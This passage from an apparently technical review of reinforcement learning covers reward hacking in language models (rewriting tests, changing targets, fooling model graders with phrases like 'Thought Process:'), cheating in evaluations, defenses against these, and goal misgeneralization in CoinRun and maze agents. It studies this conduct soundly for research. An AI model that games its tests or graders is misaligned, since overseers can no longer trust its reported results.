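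Two of the eight models trained with GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the others improved at the real task. Cheating became more common when models were trained to imitate solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before GRPO. Khalifa and colleagues had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these 15,599 solutions had passed by cheating. The models almost never cheated right after imitation training. During GRPO, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts and got worse at solving the real problem.

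The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, rewrote the test in almost every case. Llama-3.1-8B had seen the same examples but hardly ever cheated, so exposure alone does not determine whether a model cheats. In further tests on three small models, raising the share of cheating examples in a fixed number of solutions made the models start cheating earlier.

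Filtering the examples with a test that the model can cheat cannot remove the inherited cheating, but Gupta and Joshi note that filtering them by whether the original problem was solved did remove it. Khalifa and colleagues also found that models trained on this task cheated on other programming problems, such as those in HumanEval. On those problems, a language model judged whether a program had copied values from the visible tests, so the measurement depends partly on that judge.

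The Countdown-Code task is artificial, but Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as documenting similar tampering in production training. Zhang cites the same study as evidence that a model that learns to hack its reward can become misaligned more broadly. Neither paper names the training algorithm when citing the study, so a critic's role in those results is unknown. Zhang also cautions that the MBPP errors did not involve deliberate cheating, so they do not test for this broader misalignment.

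### Graders that are language models

Language-model graders can recognise correct answers that a rigid rule would reject, but a policy can learn phrases that sway them. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that approved a response that was only a colon. In a training run by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The review does not name the algorithm used, so it is unclear whether the run had a critic.

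Giving the grader the correct answers does not always prevent the policy from exploiting it. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics with Dr. GRPO, which has no critic. The grader, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had the correct answers, but the policy still learned to exploit it, and the policy's true accuracy collapsed.

Training the grader to reject known exploits can help. Gupta and Joshi review GRPO experiments in which five of ten runs on a math dataset collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers that the grader accepted. The experimenters had also searched the grader's likely outputs for short texts that made it pass wrong answers. After they trained it to reject those texts, the average number of false passes fell from 655 to 42, and none of the collapses caused by false passes recurred. A new search still found short texts that made the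 retrained grader pass wrong answers 9% to 31% of the time.

Another defense reduces the advantage directly. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini on programming problems where it could overwrite the evaluator, and it cheated in 99.9% of attempts. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and lowered the advantage of attempts that showed it strongly. Cheating fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. This worked better than suppressing the pattern only when the finished model wrote its answers, which left cheating at 72.3%. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

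### Cheating in evaluations

Tests that measure finished models have similar faults. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair bugs in real software, and tests check the repairs. In a 2026 audit by Rajan, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Stricter tests can also reject correct repairs. When language models wrote additional tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

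Models also cheat in evaluations without an attacker's help. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, which evaluates AI models, on coding agents that game their environment, for example by rewriting tests. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which scripts graded how 13 leading models used software tools. Depending on the model, 0% to 22.3% of cases involved exploiting the graders. Repairing the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the models' success at the tasks.

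These results come from evaluations, so they do not establish what the models were rewarded for in training. A model may have earned reward for similar cheating during training, copied it from examples, or found the loophole during the evaluation. Researchers would need the training rewards and earlier versions of the model to tell which happened. The review does not describe how developers trained the 13 models, so it is also unknown whether a critic contributed to their behavior.

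## What the actor and the critic each learn to pursue

Goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in new situations, can occur even when the reward is correct in every training episode. Training can correct a wrong goal only in situations where it requires different actions from the intended goal. If no such situation arises during training, pursuing either goal earns full reward, and the policy may follow either one afterwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same optimal policies in every training distribution.

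An agent that gets stuck or moves at random in a new situation has lost its skills, which is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward hacking, because the agent earns little reward in the new situation, whereas a hacking agent earns high reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the field's first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. For it to occur, they say, the training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills and must contain a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. Most real tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on which goal the network learns more easily. They expect this to be a proxy that uses simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

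### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always placing the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent with the coin in random reachable places. The agent crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

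An agent that ignores the coin still hits it often, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a scripted rule that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

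Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agent miss the coin much less often, and larger shares helped more. In those levels, an agent that runs past the coin loses the reward, so going to the coin has a higher advantage than continuing to the right-hand side.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent without reward from the new levels. Their algorithm compared pictures from training and test levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. After a person chose the coin reward, further training raised the success rate to 71.70%. The algorithm is proprietary to the company where some of them work, so other researchers cannot easily check the result.

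### Mazes, keys and chests

In the second experiment of Langosco and colleagues, a mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When the researchers moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the reward exactly.

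*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tried to repair this agent with a better reward. The researchers paused training after two thirds of the steps and ran the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of these attempts, and the researchers used its preferences to train a reward model for the remaining steps. Test reward rose for seven of the ten region sizes, but not when the cheese was always in the corner during training. The agent did its remaining training in the original mazes, so in that case it never visited a state where the new reward could distinguish the cheese from the corner.

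In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places. In the test, it could go to either a yellow gem or a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the line blocked its way to the gem. This choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines, and the agent had no way to learn from training whether colour or shape mattered.

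The keys-and-chests task used a proxy that was imperfect even in training. Opening a chest earned the agent a reward and used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

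### An actor that runs past its critic's favourite place

Langosco and colleagues then tested the CoinRun critic separately by comparing its estimates for images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin (n = 950). The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, though the coin may still have had some influence.

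This suggested that the actor might also be heading for the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. All 114 times the actor reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The researchers conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the reward had been for the coin.

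The actor and critic can disagree because a PPO agent does not use its critic when it acts. The program feeds the picture to the actor and samples an action. The critic affects the actor only during training, through the advantages of actions in states that the agent visited. Reaching the coin ended the episode, so neither part was trained on pictures taken beyond the wall, and each extrapolates there from other pictures.

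Even in familiar states, the actor and critic learn different things from the same data, although they share the layers that process the image. The agents used γ = 0.999, so if the policy always reaches the coin, a state 100 steps away is worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.05, and a state 10 steps away is worth 9.90. The critic therefore needs some sign of how near the end is, and the wall is a good one. The actor doesn't need this information, because standing still for a step has an advantage of about −0.01 everywhere in the level, and moving right is the best action in almost every image.

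A small example shows how an actor can end up ignoring the coin. Let the log-odds of moving right be b + wx, where x is +1 if a coin is visible to the right, −1 if one is visible to the left, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a coin is visible to the right in one training step out of ten. Every update that favours moving right raises b, but only a tenth of them also raise w. If updates of equal size bring b to 5, they bring w to 0.5. When a coin then appears to the left, the log-odds are 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the agent moves right with probability 98.9%.

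This example does not require an error in the critic. Langosco and colleagues likewise note that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values.

The actor and critic could keep disagreeing at the wall only because the agent was no longer learning. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 9.9 at the wall and 6 beyond it. In further training, the step through the wall would have a TD error of 0.999 × 6 − 9.9 ≈ −3.9, so the actor would start to avoid that step. It would then share the critic's mistake until experience corrected both.

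### Agents that consult a value estimate when they act

Some agents do use a value estimate to choose each action. They predict where each option leads, compute r + γV̂(s′), and take the option with the highest result. The game-playing program MuZero uses a learned value estimate this way to search possible moves. Batch-constrained Q-learning, described earlier, also picks the proposed action its critic rates highest.

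With the numbers above, a planning agent would stay at the permeable wall, because staying scores 0.999 × 9.9 ≈ 9.9 and going through scores 6. It would still ignore the coin, because the critic's estimates don't depend on it. A planning agent's critic controls its behaviour directly, even in states that never occurred in training. Searching through more options also makes the chosen one more likely to be overrated, as in the earlier ten-action example. But correcting the critic changes a planning agent's choices immediately, while a PPO actor has to be retrained.

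An evaluator can also prevent mistakes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents in which one part proposes targets and another estimates whether the agent can reach them and how much reaching them is worth. The estimator can reject wrong targets, but this helps only as far as its estimates are accurate for unfamiliar targets, so the paper concentrates on reducing its errors about which targets are feasible.

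Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, has based a general account on agents that plan this way. In his account, the agent carries out plans that its learned value function rates highly. Reward trains that function but is not used directly to compare plans. The agent therefore pursues whatever the function rates highly, which may be the reward, something that used to accompany it, or both.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

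Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that pursue reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that in general it does not. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. In his view, reward strengthens some of an agent's dispositions over others, and it is a mistake to treat it as a description of the agent's goals.

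His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. Even if the robot later understands what the button does, it has no history of acting to get the button pressed. This is consistent with the policy-gradient formula, where reward enters only through the weight on each action's score and the policy need not represent reward at all.

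One reply is that training selects for reward, because each update moves the policy toward higher expected reward and so should favor policies that get more of it. Turner answers that this selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. He compares training with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about other things.

His answer is weaker when the reward doesn't match the task during training. Some models in the previous section learned to rewrite their own tests in most attempts and got worse at the real problem. On that task they came close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But they may only have been repeating a trick that had been rewarded. Finding out would require a new situation in which repeating the trick and pursuing reward led to different actions.

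A second reply is that when an agent trains on tasks as varied as mazes, poems and programs, reward may be the only thing its successes have in common, so seeking reward would be the simplest policy that covers them. Turner accepts that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward, but he notes that it also strengthens each rewarded activity. The argument for reward-seeking is stronger for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed that case.

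A third reply is that the argument does not cover every kind of agent. If a program chooses plans by computing their reward, reward is its target by design. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay is about policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

The CoinRun agent is one such agent, and it ran past a visible source of reward. This is strong evidence against the idea that training on a reward always produces an agent that seeks it. But the result does not test for reward optimizers as Turner defines them, because getting the coin was both the reward and the task. An agent that wanted reward and wrongly expected it at the end of the level would also have skipped the coin.

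The permeable wall counts against that last possibility. If the critic's estimate is the agent's expectation of reward, the actor moved away from where that expectation was highest. The actor could still contain another expectation that nobody measured.

The 2% result supports part of the selection reply. Once some levels separated the coin from the right-hand side, training favoured the behaviour that earned more reward. The result does not show whether those agents sought coins or reward, because reaching the coin always earned the reward. CoinRun cannot test the reply about breadth, because the agent learned a single task. It cannot test Byrnes's account either, because the agent did not plan. That account predicts that a planner with the same critic would stop at the wall.

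### A goal or a habit

"Goal" may be too grand a word for an agent that always runs right. Langosco and colleagues anticipate this objection by defining goal misgeneralization with a test for goal-directed behaviour, which builds on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. The test compares two explanations of a path τ:

- **Agent:** something that heads for a goal, with occasional random moves. Its probability, p_agt(τ), is an average over all the possible goals.
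- **Device:** something that follows a fixed table of reactions, also with random moves. Its probability, p_dev(τ), is an average over all the possible tables.

A policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the test environment and its paths are more probable under the agent explanation. This definition was tested in a 20-by-20 grid. In the results table, lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

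| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test gave the expected answers, but it is weak evidence about the trained agents. The paths came from scripts that imitated each behaviour, and nobody applied the test to the CoinRun or maze agents. The devices were also very simple, since each could react only to the type of square in front of it. A device that could also react to its position would explain a walk to a fixed corner much better. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible range of goals is hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

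The objection is partly persuasive for CoinRun. "Run right and avoid what kills you" describes the actor about as well as any goal does, and Armstrong and colleagues' scripted rule collected almost as many coins. The maze agent's behaviour is harder to describe as a habit, because each maze requires different turns to reach the corner. Assuming that the agent is heading for the corner predicts its behaviour better than assuming any fixed series of moves.

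Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such behaviour is consistent across many situations. They used PPO to train 108 agents to find one object, or one and then another, in generated mazes. They then offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, many of them new, and recorded which it reached first. Their model gives each object a score and predicts that the agent will choose A over B with probability σ(score of A − score of B). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others.

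Training had not required these choices to be consistent, so their consistency is good evidence that the agents had stable preferences. It does not show what produced those preferences, because an agent that steers toward crosses more strongly than toward rings would have stable preferences even if it had no internal representation of a goal.

The preferences also depended on the agent's training history. Agents were still attracted to features of the first object after the second stage had rewarded a different object. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so neither preference holds for such networks in general.

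### Choosing training levels by regret

Randomising some levels fixed the CoinRun agent, but the developers knew which feature to randomise. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) look for a method that finds the useful levels automatically. These are called distinguishing levels, where a policy that is optimal for the proxy can fall short on the true goal by more than some amount C.

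Ordinary training maximises the average return, so it can neglect rare levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may stop at this policy. After deployment, the cheese might always be elsewhere, and the mouse might lose more than 0.5 in every maze. Their first theorem is the general result that whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the training error, some policy that training would accept misgeneralizes.

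Their alternative uses regret, the best possible return in a level minus the policy's return. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and training minimizes that maximum regret. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese outside the corner, and the regret would be above 0.5. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. By their second theorem, if training gets within 0.01 of that minimum, regret is at most 0.01 for any mixture of levels, including the one met in deployment.

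They tested both approaches with PPO in three grid worlds. The proxy was the corner of a maze in the first task and a dish that usually lay under the cheese in the second. The third task was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training misgeneralized until the share of levels that distinguished the proxy from the true goal reached about 10% in the first and third tasks, and about 1% in the second. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1%. The most advanced method, which edited levels and was given the best possible return for each, worked in all three tasks with as few as 0.001% distinguishing levels.

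That method is unrealistic, because developers seldom know the best possible return. When that return was unknown, the program used the highest return that the agent had ever achieved in the level. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent opens one, its best so far. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, so the adversary drops a level that the agent still needs to train on. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests.

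The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were so rare that the adversary hardly ever found one. When the training distribution contained none, the level-editing method succeeded only if its edits could create some.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. If it were a faulty proxy, a policy that didn't exploit the fault would have high regret, and the adversary would keep choosing the levels where exploiting it yields the most reward.

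### The same ambiguity in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of the CoinRun experiment for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They trained ten models with GRPO, which uses no critic, and rewarded the correct letter and the required format. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

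Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 99% of the test questions and got about 26% right, close to chance. It got about 67% right when trained with shuffled answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models mostly avoided this failure. They may have solved most of the training problems from the start, which would have left most advantages near zero. But Llama 3.1 8B was also good at these problems, so ability alone does not explain the difference.

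Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. The table shows how often this kind of mismatch happened, as a percentage of all test questions. The first measure compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and the second uses another language model's judgement.

| Model | Number matches, shuffled training | Number matches, always-A training | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always-A training |
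|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 11.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 5.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 29.1 |

The two measures give very different rates for the 3-billion-parameter model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both rose sharply for the models that learned the shortcut. The mismatch resembles the one between the CoinRun actor and critic. One reward trained two outputs, and only the one that determined the score followed the shortcut.

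The shortcut also spread to questions outside mathematics. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general questions, which a developer who checked only the mathematics could miss.

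In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case to study. They trained a model to imitate two characters with equal probability. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning to only the questions labelled A.

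If each character has its own logit, the gradient on that logit is the character's probability times its advantage. Suppose the model chooses Alice and Bob equally often, Alice is right 60% of the time, and Bob always refuses. The average reward is then 0.3, and the gradients are 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.15 for Alice and 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15 for Bob. Neither gradient depends on what Alice does with questions labelled B. In the experiment, the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to 0% on the same questions when they were labelled B.

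The main runs used a model with one billion parameters, and the pattern also appeared in one with 27 billion. In another version, the labels were years. After training on 2025 questions, the model still failed on 2026 and 2027 questions, and after further training on 2026 questions, it still failed on those from 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues put the characters into the model themselves, so their experiments show that reinforcement learning can select such a policy once it exists, but do not estimate how often ordinary training would create one.
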